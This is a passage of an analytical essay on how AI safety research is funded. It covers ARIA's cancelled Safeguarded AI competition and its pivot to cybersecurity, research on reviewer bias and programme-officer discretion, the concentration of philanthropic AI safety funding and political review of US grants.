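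The number of applications probably caused some of the delay. To meet the first deadline, staff would have had to assess more than 100 applications a day, unless many arrived early. Arranging contributions from new funders may also have taken time. A three-month delay can lead researchers on temporary contracts to take other jobs. The institute had asked winners to start within about two weeks of signing their agreements.

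In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. The roughly 700 applicants who failed at the first stage now have no second round to enter. The institute had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again, but gave them no individual feedback.

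Members of the team that ran the Alignment Project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, founded Resolution in 2026. Their announcement does not link this to the missing round, which budgets or a change of priorities could equally explain. Resolution soon received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, more than four times the whole Alignment Project fund. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That speed can't fairly be compared with a review panel's, because Coefficient Giving was assessing one organisation with well-known leaders while the institute had to compare hundreds of proposals. But the institute relied on its own researchers to screen those proposals and sponsor the best, so losing several of them would make another round harder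 to run, however many outside reviewers it found.

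## What happened when one programme director ran a public AI safety programme?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put one programme director, David Dalrymple, in charge of £59 million for AI safety research, more than twice the Alignment Project's fund. In 2025 he abandoned a competition for £18 million of it shortly before applications closed, because AI systems had improved faster than he expected. By the following summer the programme had a new director and had turned to cybersecurity.

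ARIA is a public body that follows the ARPA model and has considerable independence from its sponsoring government department. Its programme directors typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA argues that the limit regularly brings in people with new ideas. Parliament and the National Audit Office can examine ARIA's work. Its board members and advisers take no part in funding decisions and do not see the proposals.

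### Proofs about what an AI system will do

Developers usually test an AI system on many examples, but no set of tests can cover every situation it will meet. Dalrymple, a software engineer, had spent five years working out how mathematics could provide stronger assurance. His programme aimed to develop guarantees that ARIA compared to those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

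Suppose an AI system will help run an electricity grid. Experts write a world model, a mathematical description of how demand, weather and power stations affect the grid. They also write a specification, for example that the chance of a blackout on any day must stay below one in a million. The AI system then proposes a plan for controlling the grid, along with a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model. A small, simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it found the plan.

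This can work because a proof is often much easier to check than to find. If a controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute, one line of algebra shows that the square of the error falls by three-quarters every minute from any starting temperature, so the error can never grow. Real systems need far more complicated arguments, and Dalrymple was betting that AI could find them.

However, the guarantee holds only in the model. If the experts leave out a faulty sensor, the lights can still go out even though the proof is correct. Nora Ammann, who later took over the programme, accepts in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is hard. Dalrymple also relaxed the standard of proof early on. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a revision of his thesis, extended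 the machine-learning work beyond strict bounds on risk to include estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit, provided developers also trained the system on deliberately difficult cases.

Dalrymple hoped that a few working examples would change how companies release AI. Powerful systems would stay inside a secure facility, and only narrower products that had passed a "gatekeeper" would leave it. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas.

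| Original area | What it was meant to produce | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs | Expanded and renamed "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | AI systems that help to build the models and find the proofs | Cancelled |
| Applications | Trials in areas such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials | Redirected mainly to cybersecurity |

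The machine-learning area was to receive £18 million, about 30% of the budget. ARIA (2025) set aside £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists another 22 projects on the underlying theory, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how complex structures fit together. Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

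### How ARIA chooses projects

ARIA collects expert opinions on every proposal, but the programme director doesn't have to follow them. Under the general rules of ARIA (2024), applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages. The director and at least one external reviewer read it, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal. Discouraged applicants can still submit one.

Staff check each full proposal for conflicts of interest, security risks and fit with the call. For the machine-learning competition, ARIA added a quality check, which a proposal failed only if the director and a technical colleague independently judged it too weak. In the first phase, the director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, then assessed each remaining proposal against the published criteria. The reviewers work independently of the director, which should make it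 harder for the director to steer their scores. Everyone meets afterwards to discuss the proposals. No reviewer can advance or reject a proposal, and ARIA tells applicants that they cannot "pass" or "fail" the technical review.

The director then proposes a whole portfolio and defends it at an internal meeting. Colleagues check whether the review was fair and whether the projects serve the programme's goal, and the director may change the list in response. ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision. If a director has a conflict of interest, another director handles the proposal and the conflicted one never sees it. For small "opportunity seed" grants, ARIA (2025) requires only one reviewer besides the director, usually from its own staff, and the chief technology officer approves the choice.

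Outsiders cannot easily tell how tough the internal challenge is. ARIA names the winners but gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback. Nobody seems to have compared its directors' choices with reviewers' scores, as Goldstein and Kearney did at ARPA-E.

ARIA expects proposals to "spike", meaning they do very well on some criteria and worse on others. Reviewers score each criterion, but their overall score is a separate judgement, not a sum or an average. ARIA doesn't explain in its rules why it prefers spiky proposals, but the preference makes sense for someone building a portfolio. Suppose three teams receive marks out of ten for theory and for software. One gets 10 and 2, another 2 and 10, and the third 7 and 7. A ranking by average would put the third team first. A director who can fund two teams and make them work together would probably prefer the first two, because the programme would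 then have both excellent theory and excellent software.

This reasoning suits the theory area, which has 22 complementary projects, but it helps much less when a director can choose only one winner to do all the work.

### The competition that ARIA stopped

ARIA wanted a single non-profit organisation in Britain to do all the machine-learning work. The organisation could be new or affiliated with an existing company or university. ARIA would not let a for-profit company or a university host the work directly, because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security.

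ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), specified a length of 30 to 50 pages. Applicants could spend up to ten pages on five technical questions and up to 40 on nine organisational ones, such as how the board would protect the mission from commercial pressure. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders and, ideally, evidence that talented people would join if they won. A team with an outstanding technical idea and a weak governance plan would have struggled, regardless of ARIA's general rules on spikes.

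The preparations took more than a year. ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) invited expressions of interest in August 2024. In April 2025, ARIA (2025) offered £1 million for up to five teams to develop full proposals over three and a half months. The main competition opened on 25 June to all teams, including those without this money, with a deadline of 1 October. The winner was to start work at the beginning of 2026 and finish by the end of 2027.

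In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now thought that general-purpose AI would soon acquire many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than it had when the programme began.

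Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could, and he quickly agreed. They then called the chief executive, who told them to go ahead. ARIA published the interview on 28 November, but the decision must have come before October unless ARIA had moved the deadline.

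Deciding to fund nobody was far quicker than selecting a winner would have been. By Dalrymple's account, it took two conversations. Selecting a winner in the second phase required at least two reviewers besides the director, meetings with shortlisted applicants, a discussion of every shortlisted proposal and a formal challenge meeting. The chief executive had the last word either way, but no outside expert seems to have had a say in the cancellation.

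### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling. It would make a broader toolkit that any capable AI system could use, and would no longer build specialised AI systems to use its mathematical toolkit.

John Baez, a mathematician whose research underlies some of the work, reported that the programme had also recently cut off all but a few of the theory teams from the main project in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth. The teams that were cut off could now work on whatever they liked. One researcher had been supposed to combine all the teams' formal languages, which Baez thought would have been a huge job. Baez heard this from people in the programme and apologised in advance for any errors. ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed at least 11 of the 22 theory projects as active in September 2026, so a team that lost its place in the main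 project did not necessarily lose its grant.

Early in 2026 ARIA cancelled another competition, this one for applications in physical systems. The existing application teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few. ARIA explained on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had disproved one of its assumptions, that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. A gatekeeper does little to contain a system that anyone can already download or rent.

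Ammann became director that spring, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. In May she published a new thesis. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan depended on international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. She now considers timely agreement less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient to AI instead. AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, and she wants the agents to produce proofs that the software is secure.

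The programme chose cybersecurity partly because formal proofs had already worked there. In an earlier DARPA programme, software with formally proven components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including in a test on a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the software, which Ammann expects AI to change. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, led the DARPA programme. That makes her well qualified to challenge Ammann's choices, though she may also be more inclined than most to believe in the approach.

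ARIA (2026) opened a competition for cybersecurity projects on 20 May. By November it had announced eight projects worth £22 million in total, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code used on millions of Android devices. A rolling competition is still open, and teams can apply for about £2.5–3.5 million each, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

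### Was it right to stop?

Dalrymple's forecast about AI has held up well. By April 2026, in a test that Ammann cites, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program, a task the researchers estimated would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. If ARIA had gone ahead, it would have committed 30% of its budget for two years to developing skills that AI companies were developing anyway. ARIA stopped before it had made the award. By the time a funder ends a project that is already under way, people have taken jobs, and ARPA-E rarely used its power to do so.

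Dei Vilkinsons is less sure about part of the decision. He runs HASH, a contractor that leads the programme's work on how people and AI systems interact. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Vilkinsons agrees that specially trained models no longer seem necessary for using the toolkit. But he writes that the programme has stepped back from research on using machine learning to build world models, an area HASH still considers important and continues to invest in. HASH sells software based on such models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also has a reason not to criticise ARIA, so even this mild disagreement is notable.

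Much of the harm from the late decision fell on the applicants, who had spent the summer preparing up to 50 pages, finding backers and approaching possible staff. ARIA had paid at most five teams for any of this work. None of the applicants seems to have published an account of the cancellation, but many may want to apply to ARIA again and so have a reason not to criticise it publicly. By stopping before the deadline, ARIA did at least spare them the final weeks of work and interviews for a grant it would probably not have awarded.

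But ARIA also gave up useful information. "More likely than not" leaves a substantial chance that one of the proposals would have changed Dalrymple's mind. In the call, ARIA had asked applicants to predict how much general AI progress alone would improve each measure of success, and how much their own work would add. Dalrymple based the cancellation on his own answer to that question, though within weeks he could have read answers from several expert teams. Applicants had a strong incentive to exaggerate their own contribution, so he might have discounted what they wrote. Still, reading a handful of proposals would have taken little time for a decision about £18 million.

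His explanation in November also covered only part of what ARIA had asked for. Better AI models can replace a team that trains models to write proofs, but most of the application was about an independent, secure non-profit with a board that answers to the public interest, and better models cannot replace that. Ammann's later point about gatekeepers is a better reason for dropping that part, because without international agreement such an organisation would have had less to do. The organisation was also meant to take over maintenance of the programme's software in 2027, and Ammann now lists long-term maintenance among the questions she has yet to answer.

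The programme changed its goal much more than its method. The £18 million stayed with formal mathematics, and Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, had helped to run the programme from the start. Before that, she had led PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, and she wrote in *New executive team and board* that she had not considered leaving it until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply to ARIA. She already shared most of Dalrymple's ideas when she took over, although short terms are supposed to bring in new ones.

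There are good reasons for such continuity. ARIA had gathered dozens of specialists in formal methods, and an outsider might have needed a year to learn the programme, which had less than two years left. Dalrymple had come to doubt the original ambition. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage. Secure software fits that aim, but so do many other kinds of AI safety research. ARIA has explained why it preferred better tools to specialised AI, but has not said whether it considered spending the £18 million on anything outside formal verification.

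### Grants that take longer than the technology

Work on the machine-learning award was due to start about 17 months after the first request for interest and to last two years, a timetable that would have been normal in most fields. But if the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow more than fivefold before the work began and almost sixtyfold by the time it ended. A team planning its research in August 2024 would have had to guess which problems would still be worth solving in 2027.

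A review panel, or a director who had to follow the original plan, would have faced the same difficulty. Dalrymple was free to correct the plan, but he did so only when the long procedure was mostly over. ARIA could have lost less time by setting a date for reconsidering the award before it opened the main competition in June.

The new cybersecurity competition is much faster. Applicants had six weeks to respond, and ARIA announced the winners within about six months of opening it. Funded teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate "red team" attacks each system they produce. Ammann plans to keep revising what counts as an ambitious target as AI improves. ARIA also warns applicants on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it may make no awards in a given quarter, or may pause the competition or close it early.

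Short cycles suit work that gives quick results, such as proving that one piece of software is secure. They are less suitable for founding a new institution or for theory, where researchers may need years to find out whether an idea works. They also favour teams that have the staff and tools to begin at once. Ammann has left open whether to hold another applications competition in 2027, and any project it funded would have only months to run before the programme ends.

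## Does discretion favour established research agendas?

ARIA kept the £18 million it freed in 2025 within formal mathematics, the approach its programme had started from. A critic could call this entrenchment, because the people in charge already believed in the approach, but it could also have been the best use of the money. The decision alone cannot settle the argument, because it is consistent with both explanations. To show that discretion favours established agendas, we would need evidence that, among equally promising proposals, staff chose those from inside an agenda more often than selection by reviewers' scores would have.

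Nobody appears to have tested whether funding staff favour established AI safety agendas more than review panels do. Researchers have tested parts of this question in other fields, mainly at the NIH, and their results do not suggest that the bias is unique to staff. Reviewers also favour subjects close to their own, although they judge work in those subjects better than outsiders do. In AI safety, one private foundation supplied most of the philanthropic money in 2025, so its preferences may matter more than whether a public funder uses panels or directors.

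### How an agenda could keep its place

An established agenda can gain an advantage at several points, most of them before anyone compares full proposals.

| Route | What staff might do | What we would see if the worry were right |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Write it around one theory of the problem | Good proposals based on other theories fail for poor "fit" or never arrive |
| Encouragement | Urge people they know to apply | Acquaintances' projects do worse, once funded, than strangers' projects |
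| Reviewers | Pick experts who share the agenda | A proposal's score depends on which school its reviewers belong to |
| Track record | Reward past work in the field | Newcomers do better when reviewers cannot see who wrote a proposal |
| Shared advisers and co-funders | Rely on the same people as other funders | One funder's refusal predicts the next one's, even among equally good proposals |

Calls for proposals are the easiest to examine because funders publish them. ARIA's founding thesis excluded proposals unrelated to mathematical guarantees. ARPA-style programmes are meant to be selective in this way, and this does little harm if other programmes start from different theses. The worry about favouring established agendas would be justified if several funders described the problem in the same terms.

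It is harder to judge whether officers favour people they know when they encourage applications. Officers may know certain researchers because they are the best in their field, and those researchers would then win more often even without favouritism. The results of funded projects are better evidence. If an officer sets a lower bar for people they know, the weakest of those projects should turn out worse than the weakest projects by strangers. NSF could make this comparison for its EAGER grants, since every application starts with an outline and an officer's reply.

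The medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues came close to testing whether reviewers favour their own field, and it found that they were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. There is more evidence that funders favour applicants with a track record. NIH penalised risk more heavily in new investigators, and the Alignment Project's criteria included a team's record. But past work helps to predict results, so a funder that ignored it would lose useful information.

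When funders share advisers, an unusual idea gets fewer independent chances. Suppose two funders each have a 20% chance of backing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 36%. If the second copies the first's decision 75% of the time and otherwise decides independently, the chance falls to 24%, little better than with one funder.

### When staff depart from the ranking

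Ginther and Heggeness (2020) tested staff judgement directly, using NIH fellowships for scientists who had recently finished a doctorate. Reviewers scored the applicants, but staff and institute leaders could pass over applicants with better scores for others with worse ones, and sometimes did. Ginther and Heggeness compared these decisions with the applicants' later careers and found that the reviewers' scores identified future success in science more often than staff discretion did.

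If anything, this comparison favours the staff, because a fellowship should have helped the people they chose. It therefore gives reason to doubt that programme officers judge talent better than panels do. But it is weak evidence about whether discretion favours established agendas. The fellowships supported people at the start of their careers, and staff may have made some exceptions to bring scientists into a subject that their institute thought neglected. Continuing in academic science is also a conventional measure of success, so someone who left to start an unusual new line of work elsewhere could count as a failure.

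Exceptions can also favour particular groups of applicants. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* estimates that, in one sample of NIH applications, institutes funded about 119 from white scientists with percentiles between 35 and 59, and none from Black scientists in that range. This difference could be due to chance, because Black scientists submitted only about 1.5% of all applications. If they also submitted 1.5% of those in this range, unbiased selection would give them about two awards on average, and none about one time in six. NIH would need to check many more exceptions to find out whether its staff were biased.

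Discretion may also work against an established agenda. Volkow's staff at NIH's drug abuse institute can pass over high-scoring applications that repeat old work, and Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's directors had some preference for "creative" proposals.

### The reviewer who knows too much

A reviewer's closeness to a subject can both distort and improve their judgement. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) separates the two effects, and an earlier draft (Li, 2013) sets out the method in full.

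Li starts from a model in which a panel should fund an application if its expected quality exceeds the value of the next-best option, which sets the cutoff. A reviewer who works in the same area as the applicant also wants good science, but benefits when the area is funded. If the cutoff is 70 on a quality scale and the benefit is worth 5 points to the reviewer, the reviewer will recommend anything that looks better than 65. The panel can still use the advice, because the reviewer is better than an outsider at telling a 60 from an 80. But if the benefit is too large, the reviewer's praise no longer shows that an application deserves the money, and the panel should ignore it.

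Bias should therefore raise the chances of every application in the reviewer's area, while knowledge should raise the chances of the good ones and lower those of the weak ones. To tell the two apart, Li needed a measure of quality for rejected applications as well as funded ones, which most studies of peer review lack. NIH expected such extensive preliminary results that applicants often published the proposed work even if they were not funded. Li matched the titles of applications to papers the same scientist published too soon after the review for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the papers' citations. Funded and unfunded applications with similar scores had similar quality on this measure, which suggests that the grant money did not affect it.

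Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH's conflict-of-interest rules exclude co-authors and colleagues but not these reviewers. Good scientists attract more citations, so comparing applicants with and without a close reviewer would have mixed up favouritism and merit. NIH panels have permanent members, who serve for four years and typically assess eight to ten applications per meeting, and temporary members, who assess one or two and have less influence. The two groups are very similar as scientists. To separate favouritism from merit, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

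In the 2013 draft, which covers 93,558 applications, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was bias. That is a small advantage, roughly what an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But panels also responded more to quality when a permanent member knew the applicant's work. An extra 100 citations then raised the chance of funding by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.7 points ordinarily.

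Li then worked out what would have happened if panels had treated these applicants like any others. The funding decision would have changed for about 2.7% of the applications, and the funded research would have earned 2–3% fewer citations. In the published article, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. A funder that excluded everyone close to a subject would therefore probably make slightly worse choices.

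Closeness could still harm new agendas. Li measured quality by citations, so if reviewers favour a large, established field, the projects they choose may score well partly because that field produces many papers that cite one another. Li's result also comes from applications with a lot of preliminary evidence. Early-stage proposals give a specialist less to examine, so the gain from expertise may shrink while the bias stays the same.

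When an idea comes from outside every panel member's area, nobody on the panel favours it or can judge it well, so even an excellent proposal may look average.

Li found that reviewers close to an applicant's work were generous at NIH, while Boudreau and colleagues found that such reviewers were harsh at the medical school. These findings seem to conflict, possibly because the medical school hid applicants' names and Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by subject, while NIH's reviewers knew who had applied and had cited that person's work. If so, reviewers may favour familiar people more than familiar topics, and anonymous proposals would remove some of the advantage, though reviewers could still recognise an established agenda from its vocabulary.

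Outsiders may also react to bias before they apply. Li told the American Economic Association, in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that a student who sees a "very clubby" field may decide not to enter it. In *When the Experts Are Biased* (Love), Li says that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Their proposals would then be weaker, and a panel could reject them on their merits.

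### A panel that funded its own members

Panels can entrench insiders much more than they did at NIH. In *Negotiating science funding* (2025), Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues analysed 4,488 applications to Kazakhstan's 2017 national funding competition. Three anonymous experts, at least two of them from abroad, scored each proposal out of 36. National councils of scientists, officials and business representatives then voted on which to fund, and did not have to explain their decisions. Council members could apply for the same money, provided they left the room while the council discussed their own proposals.

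Being a council member multiplied an applicant's odds of winning by about 20, after adjustment for review scores, publications and other factors. Working at the same institution as a member multiplied them by 1.75. An applicant who otherwise had a 24% chance, the average in the competition, would have had a chance of about 86% as a member and 36% as a member's colleague. One extra point from the reviewers multiplied the odds by only 1.26, so membership raised the odds as much as about 13 extra points would. The reviewers had not scored members' proposals higher than other people's.

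Council members may have had strengths that the data didn't capture, but it is hard to believe those strengths were that large. Leaving the room evidently did not prevent favouritism, perhaps because members expected their colleagues to return the favour. Kazakhstan has since taken the final decision away from the councils, whose members now score proposals alongside outside reviewers.

Few funders let the people who vote on awards compete for them, so this case is weak evidence of how often panels favour insiders. It does show that a group can protect a small circle of insiders as well as a single director can. The councils had more discretion than most programme officers, because nobody could make them explain their decisions. But they were less closed than the headline result suggests, since more than half of the winners had poor odds on every measure in the study, including their connections.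 Medeuov and colleagues suspect that the councils chose many of these winners more or less at random.

### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety researchers depend heavily on philanthropy. Manifund, which runs a platform for public grant proposals, compares 13 of the field's funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and calls many of the figures best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Open to general applications? |
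|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Five of the seven |

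Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total. Its expected share for 2026 is 54%, but its true share for AI is probably lower because its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal funders, and the expected figure for 2026 is 3.0. This measure is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. The field is becoming less concentrated, if the newer foundations spend what Manifund expects. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

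Public funders add some variety, but not much money. The Alignment Project's whole fund is £27 million, part of it private. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave across all its causes in 2025, which was more than $1 billion (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving, 2026).

These 13 funders are also not fully independent of one another. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders in the table. JueYan Zhang runs another of the smaller funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and advises Schmidt Sciences on trustworthy AI. Zhang's fund and Schmidt Sciences both helped to pay for the Alignment Project. ARIA, a public body,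 joined Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind in a 2026 call for research on how AI systems interact.

None of this shows that the funders make the same choices. In a small field, the people who understand a subject will keep meeting one another, and a shared adviser can tell a funder about a project it would have missed. To detect copying, someone would need to follow the same proposals from one funder to the next. This is becoming easier because Lightcone Commons, a new platform that advises several donors at once, imports applications from other funders.

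Many researchers cannot submit an idea to these funders. The six that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Another six expect to give $710 million, but they take no general applications and had no open call on 1 November. They find projects mostly through their own research and contacts. Coefficient Giving did have open calls, but mainly for training, events and new organisations, so someone with an untested idea and no wish to found an organisation had few places to send it.

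### Which approaches get the money

Data on which research approaches get funded are much poorer than data on who funds them. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), a page of automated fact-checks, repeats an estimate that 68% of Coefficient Giving's $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking, which test what AI systems can do. That would leave about $9 million for every other technical approach. However, the figure is old, the budget is growing fast, and one large call for proposals could dominate a single year's grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI, but this does not show how much went to theory, tests or policy.

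Some people have founded smaller funders because they think the larger ones neglect certain research. ILIAD funds foundational alignment research, including work by people outside universities. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people. It had more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them.

A funder declining proposals that it considered good would be better evidence of neglect than a small budget or a large number of applicants. An approach may receive little money because few people have promising ideas for it, and 100 applicants may not have 100 good projects. Coefficient Giving has come close to saying that it turns down good proposals. It tells outside donors that it can usually recommend projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation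 of Moskovitz and Tuna. If that is right, some very good projects depend on donors other than the field's largest.

### One large funder or several

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) argues that the field needs several large funders. In many cases nobody could replace Coefficient Giving if it withdrew, so a single programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Li describes the same effect, in which researchers adapt to a funder's tastes before they apply. The funder's records would not show this effect, because researchers never submit the proposals that the funder might have rejected.

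Lewars runs an advisory service for donors and manages a fund, and admits a conflict of interest. The essay also gives a fair account of the case for concentration. Large funders have experienced staff, who are hard to find, and new foundations might hire them away. The new foundations might also recruit people with the same views, which would add costs without adding variety. Two funders can also pay for the same project by mistake.

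The most serious objection is that more funders give a harmful project more chances to get money. Suppose a proposal would do damage, perhaps by publishing a dangerous technique, and each funder has a 5% chance of failing to notice. If funders decide independently, the project's chance of getting money is 5% with one funder, 23% with five and 54% with 15. Lewars replies that funders can warn one another, and that a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake.

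For the same reason, a good idea that most people misunderstand is more likely to be funded when there are several funders. The case for having several therefore depends on how much harm a mistaken grant could do. If a project on the mathematics of trust between AI systems fails, the funder has wasted some money. An experiment that makes a model better at hacking could do real harm. It would make sense to have many independent funders for the first kind of work, and to ask funders to consult each other before paying for the second. Most early-stage safety research seems closer to the first kind.

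A public funder can add to this variety only if it uses different judges. If it recruits its reviewers, advisers and directors from the foundations' circle, it adds money but few new opinions. Matching funds could make the problem worse by giving public money to projects that private donors had already chosen.

### Terms, open calls and records of refusals

Fixed terms are meant to bring in new ideas, but they do so only if the newcomers come from outside the existing group. At ARIA, Dalrymple's successor had already helped to run his programme. Kazakhstan replaces about 90% of its council members every three years. In Li's data, 40% of an NIH panel's temporary members later served as permanent members, and 35% of its permanent members later returned as temporary ones. This kind of rotation limits how long one person holds power but leaves the same group in charge. To change the agenda, a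 funder would have to reserve some posts for people from other schools of thought or neighbouring fields.

Open calls reach people whom staff do not know. They also show how many ideas a funder is turning away. When grantmaking.ai, an initiative at Manifund, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Small grants can be quick, although the usual argument against open calls is the work of reading so many proposals. Applying for one of BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. By 1 November it had made 1,181 of these grants, worth about $3,000 each. Grants that small can pay for a first test, but hardly for a new research agenda. An open call does little for variety if the staff reading the applications all share one view, or if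 the call excludes rival theories.

Publishing data on declined proposals would do the most to settle the argument, because lists of winners don't show which proposals a funder rejected. Medeuov and colleagues could detect the councils' favouritism only because Kazakhstan's science ministry had published scores for both losing and winning applications. AI safety funders publish nothing comparable, and even their lists of winners are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's public database, for example, omits its $160 million grant to Resolution.

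A funder could start by publishing a table showing, for each approach, how many applications were submitted, encouraged by staff, rated highly by reviewers and funded. If theory proposals scored as well as evaluation proposals but were funded half as often, staff would have to explain why. If hardly anyone proposed theory, the funder could look for the problem in its call for proposals rather than its selection process. In a small speciality, the table could reveal that a particular team had been declined. Waiting two years to publish and merging the smallest categories would reduce that risk, and the funder could let independent researchers see the full data in confidence.

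### Discretion in the service of a government

A government can also use discretion to favour its own agenda. President Trump's August 2025 order lets political appointees do so when they review grants. To counter entrenchment, it also directs agencies to fund a broad range of recipients instead of a group of "repeat players". An appointee with no stake in a field could help newcomers this way, but would have little knowledge for telling promising ones from weak ones. Li's finding in favour of close reviewers depended on that knowledge, so a funder that relies on appointees without it introduces a new bias without getting better information.

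At NIH, an award that reached "status 19", the code for approval by senior leaders, used to go out soon afterwards. According to NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’*, hundreds of awards have stalled at that stage because of an added political review, including grants on maternal health, contraceptives and drug abuse. These delays are better evidence of political selection than rejections would be, because NIH had already decided in the applicants' favour on scientific grounds. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing the stalled awards with all awards that reached the same stage. If the review were neutral, contraceptive research would make up a similar share of both.

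In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, Ginexi sees this as part of a fundamental change to a system in which scientists decided what to fund. Scientists never had complete control, since Congress sets budgets and agencies choose priorities. Still, a government decision to spend more on cancer research is very different from government inspection of individual cancer grants. Congress can openly debate a spending increase, but officials who inspect grants decide case by case and may give no public reason.

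Political direction also reaches further than a programme director's favouritism. A director with a narrow view affects one programme, and a researcher can try another. A White House order applies to every federal agency, so a disfavoured subject may lose support from all of them at once. Political direction can also change with each election, while it may take ten years to find out whether a research agenda works.

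In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget proposed a regulation that would extend this power and let agencies end active grants early. It would also limit federal money for publication fees and international collaboration, as van Deelen reports. The proposal attracted more than 340,000 public comments. If agencies can end grants early, a long, uncertain project becomes a worse choice for a researcher than a short one that any administration would support. Limits on collaboration would be awkward for AI safety, where the specialists in one approach may be spread across several countries.

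American AI safety researchers now have more federal money to lose, because AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and NSF, funds university research on the interpretability, control, robustness and assurance of AI systems. Its awards are about $1.5 million over one year. These subjects suit a government concerned with national security, which might approve work on controlling AI agents and refuse work on unfair treatment by AI systems. Its successor might do the reverse. Both could call the choice a judgement about priorities, and reviewers' scores would be one of the few ways for outsiders to see whether stronger proposals had been rejected.

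NSF's November decision not to change its rules gives researchers a reprieve only until the Office of Management and Budget issues a final regulation.
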